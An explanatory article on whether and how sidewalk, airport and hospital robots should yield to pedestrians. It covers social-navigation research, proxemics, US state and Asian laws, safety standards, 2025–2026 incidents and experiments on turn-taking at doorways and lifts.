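# Whom a mobile robot should yield to in shared human spaces

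## What it means for a robot to yield

Mobile robots deliver meals along pavements, carry supplies through hospitals, mop airport floors and guide visitors around buildings, all places where people also walk. When a robot and a person cannot both keep to their paths, one of them has to yield, which means to slow, stop, move aside or back up so that the other can pass first or undisturbed. A right-of-way is a claim to go first that law or custom recognises. Engineers treat the problem as part of social navigation, which is robot movement that takes account of people's safety, comfort and customs as well as the robot's destination. Many of the people affected are passers-by who did not choose to use the robot.

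Suppose a parked bicycle has narrowed a pavement in Seoul to a bottleneck, a stretch that only one party can pass at a time. A food-delivery robot measuring about 73 by 55 by 73 centimetres reaches one end just as an office worker, looking at her phone, reaches the other. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked beside robots of this size for a week in one Seoul district and beside similar ones for a week in another. They found that the person usually gives way, sometimes at the last moment. The robot rarely moves first to avoid her, and instead plays a car horn or a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), which draws on the same fieldwork, adds that the robots used the horn only on people and detoured silently around dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots.

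Whether the office worker ought to yield is a separate question from whether she does, and it depends on law and on arguments about what pavements are for. If the robot waits for two people at her end of the gap, one with a suitcase and one leaning on a walker, someone still has to decide whether it should wait longer for the slower of the two or treat them alike. How much room the robot leaves is another question, because nobody can get past a robot that stops in the mouth of the gap.

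Checking whether a robot yields is harder than it looks, because people are so accommodating. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Delft in which researchers deliberately steered a remote-controlled robot as if pedestrians weren't there. People had to move out of its way, and on the whole they adapted. A robot that never yields could therefore have a long collision-free record.

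### Encounters and ways of yielding

Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation*, define a conflict as a situation in which the parties will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction, so either party can resolve it. They distinguish between preventing a conflict, for example by changing course from far away, and resolving one at close range, which usually requires both slowing down and turning. A robot that changes course early may have yielded without the pedestrian noticing.

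The same few encounters recur wherever robots and people share a space. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones, each with an ideal outcome, mainly so that researchers can stage them as test scenarios.

| Encounter | How the robot can yield | Ideal outcome in Francis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
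| Head-on | Move to one side; at a bottleneck, wait outside or back out | Both pass |
| Crossing paths | Slow, or stop short of the crossing point | Both pass without collision |
| Robot overtaking a person | Stay behind, or pass wide | Robot passes |
| Person overtaking the robot | Hold a steady line, or move over | Person passes |
| Narrow doorway | Wait to one side, or back out | No collision or obstruction |
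| Robot entering a room or lift as a person leaves | Wait clear of the door | Robot lets the person out |
| Robot leaving a room or lift as a person enters | Back away from the door | Robot leaves first |
| Blind corner | Slow before the corner | No collision or obstruction |

Slowing changes who reaches the contested spot first. Say the delivery robot is 4 metres from its end of the gap and moving at 0.8 metres per second, while the office worker is 6 metres from hers and walking at 1.2. Both will arrive in five seconds. If the gap is 2 metres long, she needs another 1.7 seconds to walk through it, so the robot has to slow to below 0.6 metres per second to let her get through before it arrives. But she may also slow down out of courtesy. At 0.9 metres per second, she would arrive 1.7 seconds later than before, and a robot moving at 0.6 would again reach the gap at the same time as her.

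Stopping can be a robot's worst choice, even when it seems the safest. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. In one clip, a couple and, close by, a mother and child walk towards a robot that would probably have cleared their path had it kept going. Instead, it halts directly in front of them. They stop too, wait a few seconds, and then walk round it on either side. The robot then sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, and the mother has to pull the child almost into a run to get past. The robot had only appeared to yield. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a name from earlier work on self-driving cars. They picked their clips from six hours of video to illustrate trouble, so the episode doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a robot's stop is hard to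 read. Pedestrians normally settle such doubts through eye contact and body language, but *Robots Among Us*, a study that included observation of delivery robots, reports that these cues are useless with a machine.

A robot needs room to sidestep, and doing so can put it in someone else's way. In another of the airport clips, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stays in place, wiggling. Then it turns to go round the queue, and the third person has to step aside.

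A robot can also yield by backing up. In *Back-off* (2021), Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler treat standing still as a poor way for a robot to show that it is giving priority. They designed a short backward movement for use at bottlenecks and compared it with three other motion strategies in a video study with 167 people, who found the backward movement the most legible. Watching a video is easier than meeting a robot in a doorway, though, and Weinberg and colleagues mention earlier work in which people did not always interpret backing off correctly. The details of the movement also seem to matter. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (2021), Reinhardt and Bengler then examined which motion parameters make it legible, given how people judge distance and how an object's size distorts its apparent speed. Backing up also requires free space behind the robot, which a crowded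 corridor may not have.

### From sensing to motion

The robot detects the people around it, predicts where they will go, plans a path and a speed, and moves, then repeats the cycle with new sensor readings. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos et al., 2023) sorts the research in much the same way. It puts perception and the prediction of what will happen next under situation awareness, and splits planning into choosing a route globally and a velocity locally. A failure to yield can begin at any of these steps, and the results may look identical to a pedestrian.

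Detection turns readings from cameras or depth sensors into objects and labels some of them as people. A robot cannot deliberately yield to someone it has not detected. A security guard in Seoul pointed at a delivery robot's "eyes" and told Cheon and Shin that they could not see sideways, so corners were the problem. Detectors can also miss some groups of people more often than others. The label then affects how the robot responds. Judging by their observed behaviour, the Seoul robots sound a horn at an obstacle labelled as a person and detour around one labelled as a dog.

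Prediction projects each person's movement a few seconds ahead. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and heading, but people tend to change these when a robot gets in their way. The mother and child at the airport changed course because the robot had halted, so a forecast made before the halt would have been wrong by the time the robot moved off. Prediction is harder still in narrow, crowded places, where someone most often has to give way. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) used delivery robots to record pedestrians, and found stable, direct walking on wide, uncrowded pavements and more hesitant, varied movement on narrow, crowded ones.

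The planner is the software that chooses the robot's path and speed from what its sensors report. It can make a robot fail to yield even when that information is perfect. If the planner gives heavy weight to delay and little to the inconvenience of others, the robot will hold its course and leave the office worker to move. But a planner that requires a wide margin around everybody may find no acceptable path through a crowd and stop the robot completely, which roboticists call freezing. In the airport clip, either a stale prediction or a bad plan could explain why the robot set off when it did. Determining which would require the robot's logs, because the video shows only the outside of the machine.

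Finally, yielding depends on how the robot moves and on the ground beneath it. A robot may brake so harshly that it startles the people it is stopping for, or so late that they have already jumped aside. In Seoul, tactile paving, drainage grates and slight inclines disrupted the robots' paths, and some robots stalled at pavement ramps, where a robot that stalled while yielding would block the way.

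Some failures start before the robot meets anyone. Brown and colleagues filmed a robot sweeping the floor around a closed airport gate without disturbing anyone. Then a plane arrived and its passengers came out through the gate. The robot got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley until the cleaning supervisor drove it away manually. Better braking would not have helped much, because the robot needed to be somewhere else when the gate opened. At this airport, the human cleaners handle that, preferably by running the robots at night.

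### How much room

Clearance is the smallest gap between robot and person during an encounter. To set it, designers tend to use proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. They particularly use the four zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966).

| Zone | Near phase | Far phase |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Contact, or nearly | 6–18 inches (15–46 cm) |
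| Personal | 1.5–2.5 feet (46–76 cm) | 2.5–4 feet (76 cm–1.2 m) |
| Social | 4–7 feet (1.2–2.1 m) | 7–12 feet (2.1–3.7 m) |
| Public | 12–25 feet (3.7–7.6 m) | 25 feet (7.6 m) or more |

Hall first based his distances on changes in the voice. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and whenever the two men agreed that the voice had shifted, they measured the distance between them. This gave eight distances, which Hall cut to four after watching people in social situations. To describe each one, he observed and interviewed healthy middle-class adults. Most were natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States, and many worked in business or the professions. Hall called the result "only a first approximation" and warned that it did not represent people in general, or even Americans in general. Later work on robots has also found that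 preferred distances vary with culture.

A more basic problem is that Hall's zones mostly describe people who are standing or sitting and dealing with one another, while a passer-by is walking past a machine she has no business with. On a pavement, the distances soon become impractical. If a robot 55 centimetres wide passes a person half a metre wide and stays 1.2 metres away, outside her personal zone, the pavement must be about 2.25 metres across. Staying out of just her intimate zone still takes about 1.5 metres. Hall himself observed that people put up with strangers at intimate distance in crowded lifts and underground trains by keeping still and fixing their eyes on nothing. Francis and colleagues similarly draw circles of 0.45 and 1.2 metres around a person in a corridor, but shrink them when the robot and person share a lift.

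### The definition of social navigation

Francis and colleagues also offer a definition that grew out of a 2022 symposium. A socially navigating robot reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that it does not worsen, and perhaps improves, the experience of the people and robots around it. They list eight principles for doing this. The robot should be safe and should cause no annoyance or stress (comfort). Others should be able to infer its goals from its movements (legibility). It should be polite, comply with social norms (social competency), predict and accommodate what others do (understanding other agents), and take the initiative to prevent or settle problems (proactivity). The eighth principle, contextual appropriateness, determines how much weight the others get in a given setting.

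That list includes politeness and norms but no rule for who goes first, though the example outcomes supply parts of one. At a door, the robot waits for a person who is coming out and goes first when it is the one coming out, as people ordinarily do. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may put speed ahead of politeness. Neither example helps much with the gap beside the bicycle, because nobody there is leaving a room and the robot is carrying lunch.

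Singamaneni and colleagues list four properties of a socially aware robot. One is that, in a conflict, the robot takes the action it expects to resolve matters in a social manner, even if that might hinder its own task. They treat only two of the four as a minimum: treating people as special entities whose safety comes first, and keeping disturbance and discomfort low. A robot can therefore meet the minimum without a procedure for deciding who goes first. They note that most existing research leaves out the conflict property because human intentions are so hard to predict.

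## What laws and standards require

In much of the United States, the law requires delivery robots to yield to people on foot. State legislatures call these robots personal delivery devices, and most of the statutes below treat them as pedestrians that rank below human ones. In Florida, *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Statutes, 2025) gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk all the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them or with traffic. New Hampshire adopted almost the same sentence in 2022, in *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* (New Hampshire General Court).

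Texas imposes a broader duty. Under *Device Operation*, in the Texas Transportation Code, a robot must yield to "all other traffic, including pedestrians", so the duty doesn't depend on who counts as a pedestrian. Pennsylvania's 2020 law classifies robots as pedestrians if they yield to human pedestrians and cyclists, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

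| State | The robot's legal standing | Whom it must yield to |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, New Hampshire | Rights and duties of a pedestrian | Pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk |
| Texas | Must follow the pedestrian rules that can apply to it | All other traffic, including pedestrians |
| Pennsylvania | Pedestrian | Pedestrians and cyclists |
| Louisiana, since May 2026 | Rights and duties of a pedestrian or cyclist, with exceptions | All other lawful traffic, though not obstructing it may be enough |
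| Georgia | Duties of a pedestrian on sidewalks and of a motor vehicle on highways | Pedestrians and wheelchair users on sidewalks; people on foot on sidewalks and roadways |

The speed limits differ much more than the yielding clauses. Pennsylvania allows 12 miles per hour on sidewalks and 25 on roads, while New Hampshire caps sidewalk speed at 10. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh told Pittsburgh City Paper that 12 was extremely fast for a sidewalk, given that people walk at 3 or 4. Pennsylvania allows machines weighing up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) before cargo. Washington State's weight limit is 120 pounds.

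*Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) gives the top speed of the robots now working in Philadelphia as 5 miles per hour, well below Pennsylvania's limit of 12. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs about 1.25 metres to stop from 5 miles per hour, but more than 7 metres from 12. At the legal limit, it would therefore have to start yielding to someone in a doorway well before she steps out.

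Louisiana rewrote its rules in 2026. Its original law, as Insurance Journal (2021) described it, required robots to yield to pedestrians and follow every pedestrian rule that could apply to a machine. It let robots travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. Act 437, which began as *House Bill No. 606* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026), instead gives a robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian or cyclist, except any duty that would "unreasonably burden" its operation. The act does not specify who decides when a duty is an unreasonable burden. The exemption probably can't remove the duty to yield, because that duty is in a separate section. But that section requires only that the robot "yields to or does not obstruct" the right-of-way of other lawful traffic, which may amount to less than letting people go first. The act also drops the requirement for lights at night.

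Act 437 also took power away from Louisiana's local governments, which could previously prohibit robots in the interest of public safety. Since 29 May, according to the legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), they can only regulate robots, and only in ways consistent with state law. New Hampshire likewise lets local authorities restrict robots but not ban them. Virginia gives robots the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* (2026) says the county may not prohibit them, though it could pass safety ordinances, for example to keep them away from hospitals and firehouses. An operator therefore has to check state law first and then local ordinances, which are more likely to restrict where a robot may go than to change who must yield.

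### Georgia's wheelchair clause

*Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach* (Georgia Code, 2022) requires a robot's operator to take care not to hit "persons traveling on foot" and to yield to them. The section mentions wheelchair users only in the next sentence, which requires the robot to make a sound within six feet of a vehicle, a person on foot or someone in a wheelchair. Someone who read only this section of Georgia's code could conclude that a robot has to warn wheelchair users but not yield to them or avoid hitting them.

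The oddly worded on-foot clause dates from 2003, and its earlier version, *Due Care to Pedestrians* (Georgia Code, 2020), covered only electric personal assistive mobility devices, such as Segways. In 2022 legislators added delivery robots to that sentence and wrote a new one about sound. One bill text from the Georgia General Assembly had set the distance at two feet and omitted wheelchairs. Someone evidently noticed the omission and corrected the new sentence, but the 2003 phrase stayed the same.

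But the preceding section, *Operation on Highways and Sidewalks; Direction of Travel* (Georgia Code, 2022), closes most of the gap by requiring a robot's operator to yield to "a pedestrian or individual in a wheelchair" whom the robot meets on a sidewalk. The claim that Georgia has no such requirement for wheelchair users comes from reading only the on-foot section. The legislature left the wheelchair rule in place in 2026, when *House Bill 986* (Georgia General Assembly) amended the on-foot section without changing whom it protects. The governor signed the bill on 11 May, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 986* (2026).

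Two smaller gaps remain. The wheelchair rule applies only "upon a sidewalk", while the on-foot rule also covers roadways. A wheelchair user crossing a road would therefore have to rely on the motor-vehicle duties that Georgia imposes on robots using a highway. Neither section mentions mobility scooters, although a delivery robot and a scooter user collided in West Hollywood, California, in 2025. A scooter user is not on foot, and a court would have to decide whether she is "in a wheelchair". *Pedestrians on or along roadway* (Georgia Code) defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot", but this doesn't settle the question because the definition applies only to that section.

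House Bill 986 also raised the sidewalk speed limit from four miles per hour to seven but kept the six-foot distance for the warning sound. A robot covers six feet in about one second at four miles per hour and in just under 0.6 seconds at seven, and the time is shorter if the person is walking towards it. The robot must now play the sound whenever it is moving within that distance, whereas previously it had to do so only when approaching. A stopped robot does not have to make the sound, so a blind person could walk into it without warning.

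Georgia also allows robots only on sidewalks where "a 48 inch clear path is maintained" for people with disabilities. It is unclear whether the robot itself may occupy part of that path. If it may, a robot 55 centimetres wide, like the ones in Seoul, would leave 67 centimetres of a 122-centimetre (48-inch) path. The federal accessibility standards allot 76 centimetres to an occupied wheelchair, so on these figures the two could not pass each other. One would have to back out, and it should be the robot because it has the duty to yield.

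### Japan and South Korea

An amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed "remotely operated small vehicles" on pavements since April 2023. They can be up to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, and can travel at up to 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking pace. They must give way to pedestrians whose path they would otherwise obstruct. The Act counts people who use wheelchairs or walking aids as pedestrians, so it avoids the problem with Georgia's on-foot clause.

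South Korea opened its pavements to certified outdoor robots later in 2023 and also treats them as pedestrians. It certifies robots of up to 500 kilograms and 15 kilometres per hour, much bigger and faster than Japan allows. Korean traffic law forbids operators to run a robot in a way that endangers or hinders other people. This is weaker than an express duty to yield, because an operator can dispute what counts as hindering someone. For instance, Cheon and Shin's office worker loses perhaps two seconds when a robot sounds its horn and she steps aside. Japan's rule would have required the robot to give way to her, but under Korea's rule the operator could argue that such a short delay did not hinder her.

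### Blocked access and disability law

A robot can obey a duty to yield by stopping and still block a wheelchair user's way. During a trial at the University of Pittsburgh, a student who uses a wheelchair complained that a Starship delivery robot had trapped her in the street. It had stopped at a kerb ramp, the only place she could get onto the sidewalk. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that Starship paused the trial and later resumed it.

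The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to make their services accessible, and in *Barden v. City of Sacramento* (2002) a federal appeals court held that this includes sidewalks. The ADA's rules for private businesses, such as delivery companies, are mainly about the premises where they serve customers. A wheelchair user stuck at a ramp because of a delivery robot might therefore have a clearer complaint against the city for letting robots obstruct the ramp than against the company whose robot was in her way.

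State laws in Florida, New Hampshire, Texas and Louisiana forbid unreasonable interference by robots, and Virginia permits robots only if they don't block public rights-of-way, according to ARLnow. None of this wording includes a time limit. Blocking a kerb ramp for ten seconds may be reasonable if the person waiting to use it is on the sidewalk, but dangerous if she is in a traffic lane. A designer can avoid having to judge what is "unreasonable" by forbidding the robot to stop on a kerb ramp except in an emergency.

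These traffic laws were written for sidewalks, crosswalks and roads, so they mostly don't cover hospital, cleaning and guide robots. Inside a building, disability law and workplace safety rules still apply to the owner. The hospital or airport that runs the robot largely decides who goes first in a corridor.

### Safety standards

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the best-known safety standard for robots that work close to people. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, meaning mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry one. Manufacturers who follow it must identify hazards, including collisions, and reduce the risk through design and protective functions such as limiting speed or stopping. A revision widens the scope to service robots generally, which covers delivery and cleaning robots more clearly.

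The standard, however, covers encounters only as a risk of injury, so a robot that always stops in time can comply even if everyone else has to walk around it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and includes requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, has a similar limitation. It governs what manufacturers may sell and leaves priority on the pavement to national traffic law.

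The ISO 4448 series is more relevant because it deals specifically with robots in public areas such as pavements and kerbsides. Designers have little to comply with so far, since the first part, published in 2024, is an overview issued as a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements. Other parts are meant to cover how robots gain access to pavements and behave on them. Even a finished ISO standard is voluntary unless a law, permit or contract makes it binding, so a city that wanted its robots to follow one would have to write it into the permit.

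### What "yield" leaves open

The statutes above use the word "yield" but do not give a test that an engineer could program. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that many American states have drawn on, defines right-of-way as the right to go first when two parties approach in a way that risks a collision unless one gives precedence to the other. This definition is close to Mirsky and colleagues' definition of a conflict, and it works reasonably well for two cars at a junction. The airport robot that halted in front of a couple removed the risk of collision, so it arguably yielded in the legal sense, but the couple still had to walk round it.

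The statutes also don't specify how early a robot must act. Georgia's six feet is the only distance in the yielding provisions discussed here, and it determines when the robot must make a sound. A collision in Philadelphia in April 2026 shows why this timing matters. Li Gordon-Washington was standing at a street corner when a robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into her from behind, leaving a scratch, and then, she said, kept coming "once or twice more". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), the robot's maker, Avride, described "minor contact" while the robot was completing a turn it had already begun. That explains the collision but is a poor defence against a duty to yield, because a robot that cannot abandon a turn when someone is in the way has to check that the way is clear before it starts. Avride said it had taken measures to make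 a repeat less likely but did not specify them.

When a robot must yield to several people, the laws don't rank them. At the gap beside the bicycle, it must yield to both the man with the suitcase and the woman leaning on a walker. The lack of a ranking usually hardly matters, because the two can decide who goes first once the robot is out of the way. It does matter when the robot can only clear one person's path by entering another's, as in the airport café queue. And if people keep arriving, a robot that follows its duty literally will never get through, because Texas and Florida have no clause that eventually lets it take a turn.

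On a ramp too narrow for two, a duty to yield implies that the robot should reverse, even if it got there first. But Florida and New Hampshire require only brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop, so a robot that can't back up safely could meet that equipment rule and still be unable to let a wheelchair user past. The sensible reading is that its operator should keep it off the ramp until the far end is clear, though no legislature has written this into law.

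### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In Chicago, Coco and Serve Robotics run delivery robots under a pilot programme. A resident launched a "No Sidewalk Bots" petition in 2025. By May 2026, it had more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 entries in its field for reporting incidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. People who sign a petition against robots are not a neutral sample, and nobody has checked the entries against the robots' logs. The entries are evidence that many people had a complaint, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents per trip.

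In early September 2026, a runner filmed several Coco robots blocking a sidewalk. In *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026), Coco blamed a deployment error that made the robots reroute all at once as they left their station for the day. It apologised, said staff had cleared them within minutes, and said it had since corrected the routing and added safeguards. Earlier in the year, one Coco robot and one Serve robot had crashed into bus shelters. Laws written for one robot meeting one pedestrian fit the sidewalk blockage poorly, because each robot may have been stationary and operating properly while together they closed the sidewalk. Coco's announced remedy was a change to its own software, which the runner would have had no way to check.

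People who want to enforce the duty to yield may struggle to find out where to report a violation. After her collision in Philadelphia, Gordon-Washington made about ten calls over half a day. The state's consumer bureau sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which doesn't regulate the robots, and a city dispatcher suggested filing a police report. The right agency was the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT), to which companies must report incidents within 24 hours. PennDOT can suspend an operator's authorisation for breaking the rules or revoke it if the robots cannot operate safely. Avride had reported the collision, and PennDOT told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was the first such incident officially reported in the state. No federal agency appears to count these incidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told the newspaper that a slow robot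 travelling mostly on sidewalks isn't a motor vehicle under its statute.

The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center found no uniform policy on delivery robots and their use of sidewalks, and it lists unclear expectations for robots' behaviour as one of the gaps in governance. In October 2025, an Uber Eats robot in Jersey City collided with a cyclist in a bike lane, leaving him with a concussion and a broken collarbone. The centre writes that the robot appeared to start leaving the scene immediately, but a bystander stopped it.

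In the best-known dispute, Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, on 14 October 2026 for blocking a delivery robot. She had regularly stood in front of delivery robots and held them up for a few minutes. She told Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, that she had thought she had "more rights than the robot". According to Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, officers ordered her to move out of the robot's path and charged her with one count of disorderly conduct when she refused, citing free speech. She planned to contest the charge and keep blocking robots.

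Marvin was right about who goes first, because Pennsylvania law requires the robot to yield to her. But that duty governs what the robot does when they meet, and it doesn't mean she may keep the robot there for as long as she likes. The charge concerned her conduct, and the dispute over it is about protest on a public sidewalk. If she had stopped in the same spot to answer her phone, the robot would still have had to yield, and probably nobody would have called the police.

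She objected that the robots take work from human couriers. Uber had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) when it launched the service in March that the goal was "not to eliminate traditional couriers" and that robots could not complete every delivery. Avride had told Fox News before the arrest that people commonly step in front of robots in a new area to see how they react, and that its machines "respond conservatively". The law requires the robots to stop for a person who steps out, but doing so also makes them very easy to obstruct.

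A week after the arrest, Avride announced that it would also deliver orders from Grubhub and the food-hall company Wonder in Philadelphia. Cuffe reported that it had roughly a dozen robots in the city at any one time. *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (PhillyVoice, 2026) describes the city council's response, a proposal on 29 October to tax companies whose automated devices do the work of people. The tax would make each delivery more expensive but would not change what a robot has to do when it meets someone on the sidewalk. Legislatures in Georgia and Louisiana did rewrite their robot rules in 2026, but the changes mostly favoured the operators. Georgia allowed a higher sidewalk speed, and Louisiana ended local bans.

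## Whether the robot or the person should go first

A robot can always yield to people, or it can take turns with them and sometimes go first. On American sidewalks, a legal duty to yield mostly determines the choice, but indoors the robot's owner usually decides.

### The case for each default

If the robot always yields, the delay falls on a machine, which cannot mind waiting. A passer-by who stops for a delivery robot loses time for an order she didn't place, whereas if the robot stops, the customer's food arrives a little later at worst. Yielding unnecessarily is also a less serious mistake than wrongly going first, since it wastes a few seconds but doesn't put the robot in a position where it may hit somebody.

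*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which most people expected service robots to be submissive. The paper's own experiment, a dispute over a lift, is based on the game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both do worst if neither gives way. If everyone knows that the robot always gives way, the person can simply go first.

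So constant yielding shouldn't make anyone hesitate as long as people can tell that the robot is yielding. Problems arise when they can't tell, as when the airport robot halted in front of the couple, or when both parties yield at once. *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Thomas, 2019) describes an experiment in which two robots running the same software met at a doorway. In four of 44 valid runs, both backed away from each other and had to try again.

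Thomas argues against robots always giving way to people, because that may not be the most efficient order. If the robot is about to enter a doorway and the person is still four metres away, making the robot back up wastes more time than letting it through. Babel and colleagues ask whether robots that do human jobs should have some claim to priority, since they act as proxies for people. Most people would let a human courier carrying someone's lunch squeeze past if he asked. But a courier held up in the corridor loses his own time, whereas a delivery robot's customer is upstairs and can do something else while she waits.

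### What constant yielding costs

How long a robot waits when it yields depends heavily on how busy the place is. Suppose it needs a doorway to itself for T seconds, people arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and none of them lets it through. Its average wait in seconds is then (e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ.

| People arriving per minute | Average wait for a five-second gap |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
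| 12 | 3.6 seconds |
| 30 | 17 seconds |
| 60 | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

A robot that always yields loses almost no time in a quiet corridor, but when one person passes every second, it gets almost no work done. Real pedestrians tend to arrive in bunches, which leaves longer gaps, so actual waits may be shorter. A waiting robot also takes up floor space, and if it waits in the wrong place, everyone else has to walk round it.

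The formula assumes that nobody offers the robot a turn. If one person in five let it go first, the robot would wait only about five seconds on average for such a person, even at 60 people per minute. A robot that could recognise the offer and move off promptly would have little need to assert itself.

Current robots don't seem to respond well when a person gives way to them. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) describes a window cleaner who stopped work and cleared a space for an approaching delivery robot. A person would have hurried through, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Some of Thomas's participants said that at doorways, a person speeds up on noticing that someone is already getting out of the way.

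### How often people let a robot go first

Thomas ran two doorway studies at Simon Fraser University in Canada and published them with his supervisor, Richard Vaughan, in 2018 and 2019. Babel and colleagues used online videos of a robot at a lift. *I Get It Already!* (Knight, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which an operator in the next room drove a wooden chair, mounted on a robotic vacuum cleaner, towards people who were busy with a puzzle.

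| Experiment | People | What giving way involved | How often people gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 2018 | 20 | Letting the robot through a doorway it was nearer to | 51% of free encounters |
| Thomas, 2019 | 20 | The same, with a robot that signalled earlier | 65% of free encounters |
| Babel and colleagues | 335 | Waiting 30 seconds for the next lift | 34–48% said they would with no request, 50–83% after one |
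| Knight and colleagues | 28 | Stepping away from a timed puzzle | 20% of trials |

In the doorway studies, each participant carried a form to a box in the next room while the robot came the other way, and then both went back. Each time, one started two metres from the door and the other four. The closer one would normally reach the door first and so had the better claim to go through first. This was the person on the way out and the robot on the way back. In the 2018 version, when the two blocked each other, the robot backed up 15 centimetres. It waited eight seconds if the person had the better claim and two seconds if the robot did, then advanced unless the person was already coming through.

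Participants almost always went first when they were nearer, but their behaviour varied when the robot was nearer. Six of the 20 always deferred to it, and five never did except, in some cases, when instructed to. The other nine changed their behaviour in the final trial, after the experimenter had explained exactly how the robot worked. Four of them began to defer and five stopped, so telling people about the rule didn't reliably make them cooperate.

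When the person let the robot through, both reached their destinations within 14.3 seconds on average, compared with 19.6 seconds when the person went out of turn. The robot needed about 12 seconds for an uninterrupted trip at its top speed of 0.5 metres per second. It was much slower than a walking adult and probably finished last most of the time, so those averages mainly measure the robot's delay. Participants chose whether to defer, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how fast they walked.

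Whether this result favours turn-taking depends on how much the robot's time is worth compared with the person's. The robot saved about five seconds when the person deferred. It had to travel roughly 2.5 metres to clear the doorway, which takes five seconds. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would arrive after 3.3 seconds, so she would wait a little under two. On these rough figures, the robot should go first only if a second of its time is worth more than about a third of a second of hers, which is hard to argue for a robot mopping a floor.

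For the 2019 study, Thomas made the robot more forthright. The robot predicted who would reach the door first. If that was the person, it pulled over well before the door, and otherwise it sped up to 0.8 metres per second, with lights and chirps to announce what it was doing. The share of people who deferred rose from 51 to 65 per cent, though a difference of that size could easily be chance in samples this small (p = 0.13). Three participants now thought the robot should never have the right-of-way, up from one. Some of the angriest comments came from people who had deferred but felt the robot had forced them to, a reaction Thomas calls "agency alienation". A count of who went first can therefore make an assertive robot look more successful than it is, because it includes people who felt forced to defer along with those who chose to.

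The lift experiment found something similar. Participants in this online study imagined coming home in a hurry with heavy shopping, to a lift too small to share with a humanoid food-delivery robot. They first read either that the robot would give priority to people or that it would not always do so. The robot then either asked, "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered, "Let me go first!", and in both cases added that the food was getting cold. Participants then chose what to do, and those who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in real time.

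Both a polite request and a command raised the share of people who said they would give way, and the increase was statistically significant in five of the six groups. People judged the polite request more acceptable, but it was not significantly more effective than the command, so a designer has little to gain by making a robot rude. In some groups, the video then showed the robot entering first whatever the participant had chosen. Participants who had meant to go first liked it much less and reported far more irritation than those who had been willing to wait.

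The largest share of people who said they would give way, 83 per cent, was in the group that expected an assertive robot and received a polite request. Babel and colleagues conclude that expectations may matter more than wording, and that the public may need to change how it thinks of robots. That seems too strong. This group was also the most willing to give way before the robot asked for anything, at 48 per cent. In two other groups, which expected a submissive robot and heard the same polite request, 68 and 62 per cent said they would give way. The 83 per cent was significantly higher than the 62 per cent but not the 68 per cent (p = 0.12). Expecting an assertive robot may have helped, but the polite request made a bigger difference, adding 28 to 35 percentage points in all three groups.

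Knight and colleagues tested a robotic chair that used gestures instead of words. They report in their abstract that people deferred to the chair in slightly less than half of the trials, but in their results they list 17 of 84, or 20 per cent. The chair got past in 47 trials, so in 30 of them it squeezed by someone who hadn't moved. Some participants called this impatient or inconsiderate.

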